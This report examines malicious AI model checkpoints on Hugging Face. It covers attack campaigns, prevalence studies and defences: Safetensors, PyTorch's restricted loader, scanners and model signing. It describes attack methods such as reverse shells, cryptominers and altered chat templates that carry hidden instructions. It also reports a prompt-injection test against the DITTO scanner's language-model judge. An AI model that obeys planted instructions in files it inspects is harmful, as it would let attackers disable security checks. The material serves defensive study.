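HiddenLayer also saw the attacker's download server deliver a different Windows program, which contacted a server already known from an attack through npm, the main site for sharing JavaScript packages. That attack installed ValleyRAT, a remote access trojan that researchers attribute solely to a Chinese group called Silver Fox, according to The Hacker News. The shared server does not establish that Silver Fox made the fake Privacy Filter, and the two attacks installed different programs. HiddenLayer says only that the campaigns are "possibly linked"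 and reports no confirmed victims.

### The fake Qwen2 models

The best evidence that anyone has made money from malicious models comes from a campaign that began in September 2026. Pluto Security found 31 malicious repositories across seven Hugging Face accounts. Antipov (2026) summarises its findings in *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену*.

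The attacker presented the models as small test versions of Qwen2, a family of language models from the Chinese company Alibaba. The intended victims were people who run models with the programs Xinference and GPUStack on servers full of graphics cards. Graphics cards are also good at mining cryptocurrency, so these servers were worth more to the attacker than an ordinary laptop.

The attack used repository code and did not depend on a software flaw. If the user had turned on `trust_remote_code`, the malicious Python ran before the library tried to load the model. Otherwise, loading the model alone did not run it. The most popular repository, MENXIANGYU/qwen2-tiny, contained no model. Its script installed a mining program, disguised it as a Linux system process, restarted it whenever it stopped, and removed any other miners it found. Some versions also opened a reverse shell, so deleting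 the miner might leave the attacker with access.

Pluto discovered the first wave because the attacker had accidentally left backup files in a test account. Hugging Face and ModelScope, a Chinese model hub, removed the linked accounts after complaints, but another 19 repositories appeared within days. The attacker later published a version that could break out of a container and take over the host machine. Hugging Face's scanners, from Protect AI and JFrog, raised no alarm because they checked for known malware and dangerous file formats and did not detect what the Python code would do.

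By 28 October, users and programs had downloaded qwen2-tiny 28,412 times, out of more than 32,000 downloads for the whole campaign. Pluto estimates that the attacker's main wallet had received about $5,000 in the cryptocurrency Pearl. Its researchers also saw nine machines, probably in one cluster, start mining at the same moment and stop about six minutes later, perhaps because an administrator noticed. Comments in simplified Chinese, servers rented from Alibaba Cloud and the hours of activity suggest a Chinese-speaking attacker, but Pluto has not identified anyone. Hugging Face had blocked the main model by 31 October, but a copy from another account was still available.

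Other people have used the Qwen2 name in the same way. *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (halaali198) describes a PyTorch file whose configuration labeled it as a Qwen2 model. Loading this file was enough to run the attacker's code, and Hugging Face's scanners either reported no issue or had not finished checking it.

### How many models are malicious?

Several groups have searched Hugging Face on a larger scale. Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2024), in *Models Are Codes*, built a tool called MalHug and ran it for over three months on a copy of the hub at Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company. The tool extracts suspicious code from pickle and Keras files without running them, then checks for patterns such as passwords being sent over a network. Experienced researchers reviewed its findings and identified 91 malicious models, 76 using pickle or one of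 its variants and 15 using Keras. The earliest dated from March 2022.

The same search found nine malicious scripts in datasets. One stole passwords and cookies from the Chrome browser, so at least some people were already using Hugging Face for theft in 2024, though not through a checkpoint.

In *A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study of AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks*, Casey, Santos and Mirakhorli (2024) loaded 12,973 model files inside a container and recorded what each one did, looking for actions such as opening a network connection or starting a program. Their tool flagged 86 files, but 72 of these were harmless because they only opened a connection within the same machine and closed it at once. Of the 14 malicious files, nine opened a reverse shell, and the other five opened a web browser, listed the files in a folder or printed a message.

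Researchers compared 1,020,755 model names with those of the 100 most downloaded models and found 1,574 possible lookalikes. About 164 of these (10.4%) had suspicious or harmful features.

Düzgün counted five malicious repositories among 3,273,389 in the most recent full search, which found the November GGUF campaigns. In May, The Next Web (2026) reported a far larger count from Protect AI, which scans models for Hugging Face. The company had examined more than four million models and found about 352,000 "unsafe or suspicious" issues in 51,700 of them.

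| Search | Models or files examined | Finds | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues, 2024 | 705,991 models | 91 malicious | 1 in about 7,800 |
| Casey and colleagues, 2024 | 12,973 files | 14 malicious | 1 in about 930 |
| Comparison of names, 2025 | 1,020,755 models | About 164 suspicious lookalikes | 1 in about 6,200 |
| Protect AI, reported in 2026 | Over 4 million models | 51,700 with at least one unsafe or suspicious issue | 1 in about 77 |
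| Düzgün, November 2026 | 3,273,389 repositories | 5 malicious | 1 in about 655,000 |

The table does not show that Hugging Face became almost a hundred times safer between 2024 and 2026, or that one model in 77 is an attack.

Protect AI's figure is so high because it counts warnings. Ordinary models often need functions that an attacker could also use, and a careful scanner flags them. In a partial count of risky calls in pickle files, Zhao and colleagues found that one common function accounted for 3,775 of 3,853, and they found no malicious use of it. The number of warnings would rise with the size of the hub even if attackers did nothing new, so Protect AI's numbers alone don't show that the problem has grown, although The Next Web reads them that way.

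Düzgün's figure is low partly because the tool Düzgün describes examines GGUF files for altered templates and hidden data, so it would not have counted a malicious pickle. Faisal reports that 226,310 of the repositories held GGUF files, and among those the rate is about one in 45,000. Leaving out the 133,058 empty repositories that Zhao and colleagues examined also raises the rate they found, to about one in 6,300.

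Neither of the 2024 searches would have counted an altered chat template, a separate script like the one in the fake Privacy Filter, or repository code like that in the fake Qwen2 models. Both would therefore have missed most of the 2026 campaigns, and nobody has published a search that covers all these methods.

A search on one day finds only what the hub's staff have not yet removed. Hugging Face disabled the 13 repositories from the ARTEX case on 24 November, two days before Düzgün's scan. Zhao and colleagues watched the hub for months and saw the share of malicious uploads rise towards the middle of 2024. They suggest that attackers were becoming more active. But older malicious models had more time to disappear before the search began, so the measured share would have risen even if the true rate had stayed the same.

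The searches may also have missed models that they were designed to catch. Casey and colleagues checked a random sample of 383 files by hand, found none malicious, and concluded that their tool had missed nothing. The sample was too small to support that conclusion. If the tool had missed another 14 malicious files among the 12,973, a random sample of 383 would still have contained none of them about two times in three.

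Finally, the counts measure uploads, and one person can upload many models. Ten of the 91 models that Zhao and colleagues found came from star23, and all nine reverse shells that Casey and colleagues found used the same code with different addresses. That code closely matches what JFrog found in goober2. The three sets of results from 2024 probably include some of the same files, and certainly much the same code, so they shouldn't be added together.

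These rates don't measure the insurer's chance of downloading a malicious model, because its staff do not pick repositories at random. Most repositories on the hub have few users, and a company that takes a well-known model from its original publisher faces a much lower risk than these rates suggest. Someone who picked a model from the top of the trending list on 7 May 2026 faced a much higher risk.

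### Why downloads are not victims

News reports about malicious models usually lead with the number of downloads, but that number counts file requests, many of which come from programs. Ant Group downloaded about 706,000 models to copy the hub, including all 91 malicious ones. JFrog's scanner examined new models several times a day. A server that downloads its model whenever it starts can add to the count each time. Hugging Face also reports downloads over a moving window, which covered 30 days when Casey and colleagues collected their data in March 2024, so totals from different dates may cover different periods.

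Attackers have a reason to inflate a model's popularity figures, because people treat popularity as a sign of safety. HiddenLayer's analysis of the fake Privacy Filter suggests that someone did this on a large scale.

Someone who downloads the file may still not be harmed. The attack in the fake Privacy Filter worked only on Windows, the one in the fake Qwen2 models needed a setting that is off by default, and the early copies of Mir2k's models lacked the altered template.

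The download figure is a poor estimate of the number of victims and not even a reliable upper limit. Düzgün reasons that the number of affected users cannot exceed the number of downloads, but this is true only if each download stays with one person. If the insurer copied a malicious model into its internal registry, one download could reach twenty servers. Copies on other sites, such as the timdedid model on Ollama, also have separate counts.

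The money or data that reaches the attacker is better evidence of how many machines were compromised than download counts are. In the Qwen2 campaign, Pluto watched nine machines join the mining and saw money arriving in the wallet. Those nine are the only victims anyone directly observed, against 28,412 downloads of the main model. But nine machines could not have earned anything close to $5,000 in six minutes, so either many others were mining or the wallet had income from elsewhere. In the ARTEX case, JFrog was able to look for stolen data and found none from a real victim. The program in the fake Privacy Filter sent stolen passwords to the attacker's own server, so outsiders cannot tell how many it collected.

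### Experiments or crime?

Some people who have studied these models think the threat is mostly researchers and novices trying things out, and the 2024 finds give them good reason to. JFrog classed only about a tenth of its finds as "truly malicious". In two of the files that opened a web browser, Casey and colleagues found a comment in which whoever wrote it boasted about being "extra sneaky" while tidying up afterwards, which reads like somebody practising. Zhao and colleagues also classed some of their finds as experiments that did no direct harm.

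Security companies have uploaded some malicious models themselves. JFrog uploaded a test model from an account called MustEr to show that Hugging Face's scanner would miss it. Zhao and colleagues use a model from the same account as their example when they explain how their tool takes a malicious pickle apart.

An experiment can still be dangerous. The star23 models had warnings on their pages, but loading a model by name in a program does not display them, and the reverse shell would have connected to a real server. JFrog argues that responsible researchers do not publish working attacks, and that whoever made these models broke that rule. A novice with remote access to a company's network may do less harm than a professional criminal, but the company cannot tell which one it is dealing with.

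The 2026 campaigns are much harder to explain as practice. They involved hundreds of fake likes and the collection of strangers' browser passwords, neither of which is needed for testing a script or doing research. The person behind the Qwen2 models came back within days of losing the first set of accounts and kept improving the software. The sum of $5,000 is small, but the accounts were free and the software ran on the victims' servers, so even a modest return may make the attack worth repeating.

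These criminals also relied less on pickle than the earlier experimenters had. The victims of the fake Privacy Filter had to run a script, the victims of the fake Qwen2 models had to allow repository code, and Mir2k's had to paste a command. A malicious pickle would have run its code as soon as the victim loaded it without restrictions. PyTorch's change to weights-only loading in 2025 and the scanning of pickle files may have made that route less rewarding. But nobody has interviewed the attackers, and companies may simply publish reports about new methods more readily now than about another malicious pickle.

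It is difficult to say whether criminals now outnumber the people running experiments. The 2026 accounts come mainly from security companies, which have a commercial interest in the threat. These companies report the cases they find most striking and leave out the harmless tests they came across. To find out, somebody would have to sort a full year's finds from 2026 as Zhao and colleagues sorted theirs in 2024.

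## How well do safer formats, restricted loaders and scanners stop malicious checkpoints?

An attacker can do very little through weights loaded from a Safetensors file, because the format has no way to call a function. Restricted loaders make pickle files much safer, but they reject some ordinary models, and PyTorch's restricted loader has had serious flaws. Scanners are the weakest of the three defences. Most either miss some malicious files or flag so many harmless ones that a warning is weak evidence of an attack. All three defences deal mainly with code that runs during loading, so an insurer that used them all could still load a chat template with a hidden instruction.

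### What Safetensors leaves out

Unlike a pickle file, a Safetensors file has no place for instructions. According to Hugging Face's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026), the file starts with a header of at most 100 megabytes, written in JSON, a common text format for structured data. The header gives each tensor's name, shape, number type and position in the file. The rest of the file is raw numbers.

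To load a tensor, a program looks in the header to find where the tensor's bytes are stored, then reads them. A program can still mishandle a file of this kind, as the llama.cpp bugs showed for GGUF, so the safety of Safetensors depends on the code that reads it.

### What the auditors checked

Hugging Face, EleutherAI and Stability AI ordered an outside audit of Safetensors in 2023, before making it their default format. *Safetensors Library Security Assessment* (Dahlgren, Hussain and colleagues, 2023) describes the work, which two consultants from Trail of Bits did in five days. They looked for ways a malicious file could run code or crash the program. They also checked whether Hugging Face had described the format precisely enough for different programs to read a file the same way.

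EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default* reports that auditors found no critical flaw in safetensors that let a file run an attacker's code. They read the code, ran automated tools on it, and generated random tensors to test that saving and loading gave back the same data. They found ten problems and rated none of them as high severity.

One problem was that the library did not check whether the tensors filled the whole file, so an attacker could attach other data to the end. The auditors made files that were valid both as Safetensors and as another type, such as a ZIP archive or a Keras model. Two programs could have opened the same file and loaded different models. Hugging Face changed the library to reject files with extra data at the end. This check would have ruled out Mir2k's hiding place in November 2026.

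The auditors also found that an integer overflow could make the library miscalculate a tensor's size. The same kind of error later put llama.cpp's users at risk. Here it would probably have caused a crash, because Hugging Face's developers wrote the library in Rust, a programming language that normally stops a program from reading or writing outside its own memory.

Hugging Face resolved nine of the ten problems within about a month. The library still accepts empty tensors, a minor problem that Hugging Face left because PyTorch itself produces them.

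One of the nine findings concerned the library's script for converting PyTorch files to Safetensors, which loaded the pickle file without restrictions. The auditors suggested warning users at first and switching to restricted loading later. The finding was marked "resolved" although Hugging Face had only added a warning. The auditors could not rate its severity because they did not know whether Hugging Face ran the script on its own machines. In 2024 HiddenLayer showed that the hub's conversion service had the same weakness.

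The audit covered one version of one library, but other programs read Safetensors files with their own code. Dahlgren and colleagues found that some of these programs accepted headers that contained the same name twice, which Hugging Face's library rejected. An attacker could use this to make a file that loads different weights in different programs. A company might then test a harmless model and run a harmful one from the same file. Hugging Face responded by improving the format's documentation, which helps only if the developers of the other programs follow it.

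### What Safetensors does not cover

The Safetensors library does not check the quality of the weights. It accepts values that are not valid numbers, and it cannot detect a backdoor, because the weights of a backdoored model are ordinary numbers. It also has no effect on the repository's code, configuration and chat template, which work the same way whichever format holds the weights.

A repository can also contain the same model in pickle format. Kellas and colleagues found in March 2025 that repositories with both formats were getting 1.7 billion downloads a month, and those with only pickle files another 400 million. The pickle-only repositories included 29 of the 100 most downloaded models and more than 500 models from Meta, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Intel.

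Newer figures suggest that publishers of new models use pickle much less. In *DITTO*, Qin, Li and colleagues (2026) examined 10,023 repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026 that had more than 1,000 downloads a month, and found pickle files in 929 (9.3%). Kellas and colleagues' 44.9% covered popular repositories of any age, so the two figures do not show that pickle's overall share fell by four fifths in a year. Old models stay on the hub, and many remain popular.

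New models also still use pickle. OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM published pickle files during the period, and users downloaded the most popular one, from OpenAI, 7.2 million times in a month.

The share may fall further if PyTorch changes its own saving format. Safetensors joined the PyTorch Foundation in April 2026, and the Safetensors and PyTorch teams are working on letting PyTorch use the format internally. Researchers who use PyTorch's ordinary saving command might then produce Safetensors files without thinking about security.

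### PyTorch's approved list

An organisation that needs a pickle file can load it with a restricted loader. PyTorch introduced one, its weights-only mode, in version 1.13 in November 2022 and made it the default in version 2.6.

According to PyTorch, weights-only mode cannot import anything while it reads the file. It allows only the functions and classes needed to rebuild plain tensors, along with some basic types. If the file refers to anything else, loading stops with an error.

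The user can then add the missing function to the approved list or turn the mode off. Adding the function is safer, but the user has to decide whether an attacker could misuse it. For older checkpoints that contain a whole model object, PyTorch recommends turning the mode off, which is reasonable for a file from the user's own archive but dangerous for one from a stranger.

Kellas and colleagues measured how often this problem comes up in the 1,500 most popular repositories that offered only pickle files. Of the 1,426 they could examine, 219 (15.4%) had at least one file that needed a function or class outside the default list. Those repositories had 79.6 million downloads in a month.

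*ShadowPickle* (Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun, 2026) found far fewer rejections among the 3,000 most-liked text-generation models: weights-only mode rejected 54, or 1.8%. An organisation that uses only mainstream language models may therefore hardly notice the restriction, while one that works with images or speech may run into it often.

Some libraries turn the protection off without asking the user. Flair, a library for analysing text, needs functions outside the approved list, so its developers disabled weights-only mode in its loading function. Anyone who loads a flair model with that function gets no protection from the mode, even with the latest version of PyTorch. Hugging Face's scanner flags suspicious functions in one flair model with over a million downloads. Kellas and colleagues found that the model was harmless, but only after going through its instructions and then flair's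 source code, which few users would do.

### Flaws in weights-only mode

In April 2025 PyTorch's developers disclosed that a malicious checkpoint could run commands on a user's computer even when loaded in weights-only mode. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025) rates the flaw as critical, at 9.3 out of 10, and lists version 2.5.1 and earlier as affected. CERT.dk's *GHSA-53q9-r3pm-6pq6* (2025) credits the researcher Ji'an Zhou with finding it and notes that PyTorch's documentation had described the mode as safe.

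PyTorch 2.6.0, released in January, fixed the flaw, so users who kept up to date already had the fix when the flaw became public. The mode was off by default in the affected versions, so the flaw affected careful users in particular, who had turned the mode on for protection and could reasonably have believed that it was safe to open a stranger's file.

A second flaw became public in January 2026. OSV's *PyTorch Vulnerable to Remote Code Execution via Untrusted Checkpoint Files* (2026) explains that weights-only mode did not properly check some pickle instructions or the information about stored tensors, so a malicious file could corrupt the program's memory and possibly run code. The list of approved functions did not prevent this because the attack exploited an error in the loader and did not need a forbidden function.

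PyTorch fixed that flaw in version 2.10.0, but many computers have older copies. Debian's *CVE-2026-24747* lists the PyTorch packages in two releases of the Debian operating system as vulnerable. One is version 2.6.0, which fixes the 2025 flaw but not the newer one. An insurer that wrote "version 2.6 or later" into its security rules in 2025 would need to change them.

Later in 2026, Pradhan and colleagues reported that one of their attacks got past PyTorch's default restricted loader and many scanners, including all those on Hugging Face.

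### PickleBall: a separate list for each library

PyTorch has a single default list of allowed functions, which leaves out many that only certain libraries need. Kellas and colleagues built PickleBall to produce a separate list for each library by reading its source code.

The tool starts with the class that defines the library's model. It works out what types of object the model can contain and which functions Python needs to rebuild them, then repeats this for each of those objects until it finds nothing new. This produces a list of names that the pickle file may import and a much shorter list of functions that it may call. For YOLOv11, a family of image-recognition models, the lists had 1,816 and 61 entries.

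Reading source code does not always reveal everything a model needs, because Python programs can add new parts to an object while they run. So when a file refers to something that isn't on the list, PickleBall substitutes a harmless stand-in object and continues. It stops with an error only if the program later tries to use the stand-in. Many models contain leftover training details that nobody uses afterwards, and the stand-ins let these models load.

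The researchers tested PickleBall on 84 malicious models and 252 ordinary ones from 16 libraries. They counted an ordinary model as a success only if it loaded and gave the same answer to a test input as it did without PickleBall. PickleBall succeeded with 201 of the 252 (79.8%), and weights-only mode succeeded with 157 (62.3%). Both blocked all 84 malicious models.

The overall percentages depend heavily on which models the researchers chose. All 95 of the models that weights-only mode refused came from four libraries, and 51 of those were YOLOv11 models. PickleBall loaded 17 of the 18 flair models, where weights-only mode loaded none, but only 15 of the 51 YOLOv11 models. It also failed to load two speech models that weights-only mode could load. For someone choosing between the two, the results for the library they use are more informative than the average.

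The perfect score on malicious models is also less impressive than it looks, because the test contained few attacks that other tools had not already caught. Earlier searches of Hugging Face had found 82 of the 84 models, and the researchers made the other two. Qin and colleagues later examined one of the 84 by hand, ran it in isolation and concluded that it was not an attack.

Kellas and colleagues found that PickleBall added an average of 2.6% to the time the Python version of the pickle machine spent reading the pickle. Python normally uses a faster version written in C, so the extra time might be more noticeable in everyday use, although the typical delay in the test was under half a millisecond. Producing the lists took 9 to 30 seconds per library, and users would have to repeat this only when the library changed.

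PickleBall is not ready for general use. The researchers had to edit the source code of five of the 16 libraries by hand before the tool could analyse them, and users need to know which library a model belongs to. An attacker might also be able to do harm by combining functions on the approved list, though Kellas and colleagues knew of no such attack.

### How scanners decide

A scanner examines a file and reports what it finds, and the user decides whether to load it. This makes scanners easier to adopt than restricted loaders, because an ordinary model that uses an unusual function can still load. But a scanner protects only users who see its report and act on it.

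Some scanners, such as Protect AI's ModelScan, flag a file if it refers to a function on a list of dangerous ones. They raise fairly few false alarms but miss attacks that use a function that isn't on the list. The list will always be incomplete, because Python has a huge number of modules and anybody can publish a new one.

Fickling, a tool from Trail of Bits, can check files against a list of allowed functions and flag everything else as suspicious. This catches unfamiliar attacks but also flags ordinary models that need functions from machine learning libraries. PickleScan uses lists of both allowed and forbidden functions, labelling forbidden ones as dangerous and those on neither list as suspicious.

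A trial run loads the model in isolation and records what it does, as in ModelTracer, the tool that Casey and colleagues built for their 2024 search. This can catch an attack whichever function the attacker used. But malicious code may do nothing during the trial, for instance because it detects the test environment, and the scanner needs a definition of harmful actions. The run also needs proper isolation because it may execute the attacker's code. Qin and colleagues left ModelTracer out of their comparison because of this risk.

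Kellas and colleagues ran two of these scanners on the same 336 models as the restricted loaders:

| Tool | Method | Malicious models caught, of 84 | Ordinary models flagged or refused, of 252 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | List of forbidden functions | 75 | 16 |
| ModelTracer | Trial run | 44 | 0 |
| PyTorch's weights-only mode | One list of allowed functions | 84 | 95 |
| PickleBall | A list of allowed functions for each library | 84 | 51 |

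ModelTracer scored low mostly because its narrow definition of harm leaves out reading and writing files. The trial-run method could do better with a broader definition, but it would probably also raise more false alarms.

### What the hubs use

Hugging Face shows results from five scanners, according to Pradhan and colleagues. Its own pickle scan combines forbidden and allowed lists, as PickleScan does. Protect AI and JFrog supply the other two model scanners but do not publish the code of the versions that Hugging Face uses. The general malware scanners ClamAV and VirusTotal check for known viruses.

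Other hubs check models less. Pradhan and colleagues found that GitHub and ModelScope have no scanner designed for models. OpenCSG, a smaller hub, has one called Gentel, but it did not scan the test models the researchers uploaded. None of the hubs they describe uses ModelTracer.

Hugging Face shows users each pickle file's scan result as a label. Qin and colleagues collected the labels of 8,859 pickle files in popular new repositories. Hugging Face had marked 5,840 as safe, 2,998 as needing caution and 21 as unsafe. The researchers read the instructions in all 21 "unsafe" files and found nothing malicious. Most were versions of YOLO models that used a general-purpose Python function to reconnect parts of the network. A scanner that checks only function names cannot distinguish this use from an attack.

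A warning that appears on a third of the files gives users little reason to investigate any one of them. The absence of a warning doesn't prove that a file is safe either, because another 685 pickle files in the sample had no valid scan result.

### DITTO: judging how a function is used

Qin and colleagues designed DITTO to check how a file uses a function as well as the function's name. It finds the pickle instructions with the machine learning library's own loader, so it checks the same instructions that would run on the user's machine. It then imitates the pickle machine, but when the file tries to import or call something that could be dangerous, DITTO records the attempt and continues with a placeholder instead of running the function.

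The full record can be very long, so DITTO keeps only the steps connected to functions that are not on PyTorch's approved list. For one malicious file, this reduced 258 steps to two. A language model then classifies the remaining steps by whether they look like an attack or the normal rebuilding of a model. The user gets the recorded steps with the verdict and can check it against them.

In a test on 959 ordinary pickle files and 92 malicious ones, many of them from the PickleBall test, DITTO caught all 92 malicious files and wrongly flagged an average of seven ordinary files per run, or 0.7%. PickleScan also missed none of the malicious files it could scan, but it wrongly flagged 28.7% of the ordinary ones. ModelScan wrongly flagged 4.9%, missed seven malicious files and could not scan about a fifth of the collection. Fickling flagged 99.5% of the ordinary files, so its warnings were almost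 useless for telling malicious files from ordinary ones.

These rates depend on the test files. Pradhan and colleagues recorded no false alarms from PickleScan on 3,000 popular models, but this was close to guaranteed because they had used Hugging Face's scanners, which include a version of PickleScan, to check that the models were harmless. Qin and colleagues deliberately included the files that Hugging Face had wrongly labelled unsafe, so their test was harder for the older scanners than a random sample would have been.

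DITTO's accuracy also depends on the language model that gives the verdict. The main results came from DeepSeek-V4-Flash. With GPT-4.1-nano, DITTO missed 24 of the 92 malicious files, mostly demonstrations that ran a command without doing damage. With Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, it made no mistakes. In about a third of the false alarms with DeepSeek, the model's explanation described the file as harmless, contradicting its verdict.

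An attacker could put text in the pickle file that tells the language model to ignore the danger. The researchers tried a version of this, and DITTO still identified the attack, but they describe the test as preliminary and acknowledge that a more sophisticated attempt might succeed. DITTO also takes about four seconds per file, roughly 20 times as long as the other scanners. That is fast enough for a company but amounts to a lot of time for a hub with millions of models.

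### Why most warnings are false alarms

Even an accurate scanner produces mostly false alarms when malicious models are rare. If one model in 10,000 is malicious, a scanner that catches every malicious model and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones raises about 100 false alarms for each malicious model it catches. Zhao and colleagues found a similar share of malicious models in 2024, about one in 7,800.

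Out of 10,000 models, the scanner flags the one malicious model and about 100 of the 9,999 harmless ones. A flagged model therefore has only about a 1% chance of being malicious. In general, if *p* is the share of models that are malicious, *d* the share of those that the scanner catches, and *f* its false-positive rate, the chance that a flagged model is malicious is:

*p* × *d* / (*p* × *d* + (1 − *p*) × *f*)

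With the numbers above, this is 0.0001 / (0.0001 + 0.009999), or 0.99%.

In *Learning From the Best*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) counted 2,669,509 public repositories on Hugging Face on 28 February 2026. At the same rates, about 267 of them would be malicious, and the scanner would also flag about 26,700 harmless ones. At ten minutes per warning, a reviewer would need about 4,500 hours to check them all, more than two years of full-time work.

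The false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.01% for half the warnings to be real. DITTO's rate of 0.7% would give about 70 false alarms for every malicious model. The perfect result with Gemini came from only 959 harmless files, which are too few to measure such a low rate. A scanner that wrongly flagged 0.3% of harmless files would have about a one in 18 chance of flagging none of the 959.

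False alarms are a much smaller problem for the insurer than for the hub. If the insurer brings in 50 models a year, a scanner with a 1% false-positive rate will raise a false alarm about once every two years. Any single warning is still probably wrong, but warnings are rare enough for someone to read the file's instructions each time. The insurer could even use a strict list of allowed functions, which would be unworkable for a hub, and add the few functions that its own models need.

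## What do hashes and signatures prove about a checkpoint?

A digest shows whether two copies of a file are the same, and a signature shows who approved a particular set of files. Neither shows that the files are harmless. But both can catch a replaced checkpoint that a scanner would miss, such as one with a backdoor in its weights, because they don't require recognising what the attacker changed.

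### One signature over many files

A program computes a file's digest by running the whole file through a hash function. The most common hash function, SHA-256, returns 64 characters whether the file holds one sentence or five gigabytes of weights. Changing a single byte produces an unrelated digest, and nobody knows a practical way to build a second file with the same digest as the first.

Most large checkpoints consist of several files. IBM's *granite-4.1-8b*, a language model repository on Hugging Face, splits about 17.6 gigabytes of weights across four Safetensors files. It also has an index of which file contains which tensor, a configuration file, tokenizer files and a chat template. An attacker could change any of these files, so each needs its own digest. Engineers call the list of filenames and digests a manifest.

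The publisher then signs the manifest. Software computes the signature from the manifest and a private key, which only the publisher should have. Anyone can use the matching public key to check that the signature belongs to that manifest, but not to make a new signature. In IBM's repository, the signature is in a file called `model.sig`.

To verify the model, the user's software checks the signature on the manifest, computes the digest of each file, and compares the results with the digests in the manifest. Any mismatch fails the check. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI, recommends one signature covering all the files, because signing each file separately would let the files get out of sync and require users to run several checks. Since the manifest lists a digest for each file, a user can still check only the files they need, such as the Safetensors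 weights in a repository that also holds pickle files. This is safe only if the loading program can't open one of the unchecked files instead.

Any edit to a listed file invalidates the old signature. IBM's signature file is about a month newer than its weights and dates from the same time as the latest change to the README. The README is on the list, so IBM presumably had to sign the model again after changing it.

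Some organisations sign only the weights. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes this as common practice and notes that an attacker can then alter the chat templates and settings files without invalidating the signature. The paper's attack relies on this gap. Signing the whole release and verifying the signature when the model runs would prevent the attack.

### Three separate claims

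Suppose the insurer downloads a model from a small research lab. It may want to know whether its copy matches the one on the lab's list, whether the lab published that list, and whether the lab trained the model as it describes.

A matching digest shows that the copy is identical to the original, provided the insurer compares it with the right digest, but the match doesn't show who made the file. For that, the insurer needs a signature, which ties the manifest to whoever controls the signing key, and an independent reason to believe the key belongs to the lab. To learn how the lab made the model, the insurer needs a provenance record, which is a signed statement of the process and the inputs, such as the training data and any earlier model the lab started from.

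A publisher can also sign a statement about a model's properties, such as its score on a benchmark. The signature proves only that the publisher made the statement, so it is still valid if the score is false. The Coalition for Secure AI therefore advises users to decide which publishers they trust before checking any signatures, and to trust a publisher less if one of its claims turns out to be false.

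### Where the expected digest comes from

Comparing digests reliably detects tampering only if the expected digest comes from somewhere the attacker could not change. A digest copied from the model's web page would reveal a damaged download or an altered mirror copy, but not a change to the file by an intruder who had also replaced the digest on the page.

The digest that the insurer itself recorded months ago is better evidence, but if the file was already malicious then, every later comparison will still succeed.

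Pinning a revision works in much the same way, because a full commit identifier is itself a digest. But hubs usually store large files such as weights outside Git's history, and the repository holds only a small pointer to each one, containing its digest. The commit identifier fixes the pointer, so it protects the weights only if some program hashes the downloaded file and compares the result with the digest in the pointer. Pinning also doesn't protect a file in the local cache, because libraries open it without recomputing its digest.

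*Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (Kliukovkin, 2026) proposes a digest check for KServe, an open-source system for running models on clusters. KServe often downloads a model again each time it starts another copy of a server, and it does not verify the files from those downloads. Under the proposal, the operator would write the expected digest into the server's configuration, and the server would not start if the files did not match. KServe's developers were still reviewing the design when the paper appeared in July.

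Hashing adds almost no time if the software does it while the data arrives. In Kliukovkin's test with a 140-gigabyte model, this added less than 0.1% to a download of about 37 minutes. Reading the files back afterwards to hash them added 53%, or roughly 20 minutes.

The quick check can't detect changes made to the files on disk after the download. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends checking again just before loading, which probably takes the full 20 minutes for a model this size. Kliukovkin's design skips the second check. It gives the model server read-only access to the files and trusts every other program that shares the storage.

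### OpenSSF Model Signing and Sigstore

The main standard for signing models comes from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a signature file that contains the list of digests and one signature over that list. The file is stored alongside the model, so the publisher doesn't have to change the model's format, and the standard works for models of any size or type. It accepts several kinds of key, including a company's existing certificates and temporary keys from a service called Sigstore.

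Verifying a signature made with an ordinary key is simple. The software uses the public key of a known, trusted party to check the signature against the manifest, according to Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025). Managing the keys is harder, because the publisher has to keep a private key secret for years and every user has to get the right public key.

Sigstore was designed for open-source software and replaces the long-lived key with an account. Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that open machine learning models have a supply-chain problem that attackers already exploit, and they propose Sigstore signatures as a first remedy. Signing a model works like this:

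1. The publisher's software creates a new pair of keys.
2. The publisher signs in to an account with an approved provider, such as Google or Microsoft.
3. Sigstore issues a certificate that links the new public key to that account. The certificate typically lasts about ten minutes.
4. The software signs the model and sends a record of the signature to Rekor, Sigstore's public log. The publisher no longer needs the private key.

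The user receives the signature, the certificate, and proof that the log contains the record. The user has to know which account should have signed, rather than a public key. IBM, for example, tells users of its Granite models to expect an IBM email address and IBM's sign-in service.

Anyone can read the log, and its operators cannot remove an entry without others being able to tell. A publisher that watches the log can spot a signature that somebody else made in its name. The log also makes it harder to give one victim a special version of a model, because that version would need its own public entry. Meiklejohn and colleagues took the idea from Certificate Transparency, a set of public logs built after a 2011 break-in at DigiNotar, a company that issued the certificates browsers use to recognise websites. Website owners can use these logs to find false certificates issued for their sites,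 though the logs don't prevent anyone from issuing them.

Signing a large checkpoint takes much less time than saving it, so speed is not much of an objection. On the fastest machine that Meiklejohn and colleagues tested, hashing a one-terabyte file took 13 minutes, while saving it took 69. Signing added about half a second to the hashing time, and checking a signature added about six milliseconds.

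### Who signs models in 2026

NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in NGC, its model catalogue, since March 2025, according to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. The catalogue shows a "Signed" badge, and users can verify a model with NVIDIA's public certificate. NVIDIA's instructions have the user download the model, the signature and the certificate from NVIDIA's servers. An intruder who controlled those servers could therefore fool a first-time user by supplying three files that match one another. A user who had saved the certificate earlier would notice that it had changed.

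IBM signed all its Granite 4.0 checkpoints on Hugging Face and has continued with version 4.1. It names the expected signer on its own website, where someone who broke into Hugging Face could not alter it. But IBM still labels the signing feature experimental and warns that it may change in ways that break existing setups.

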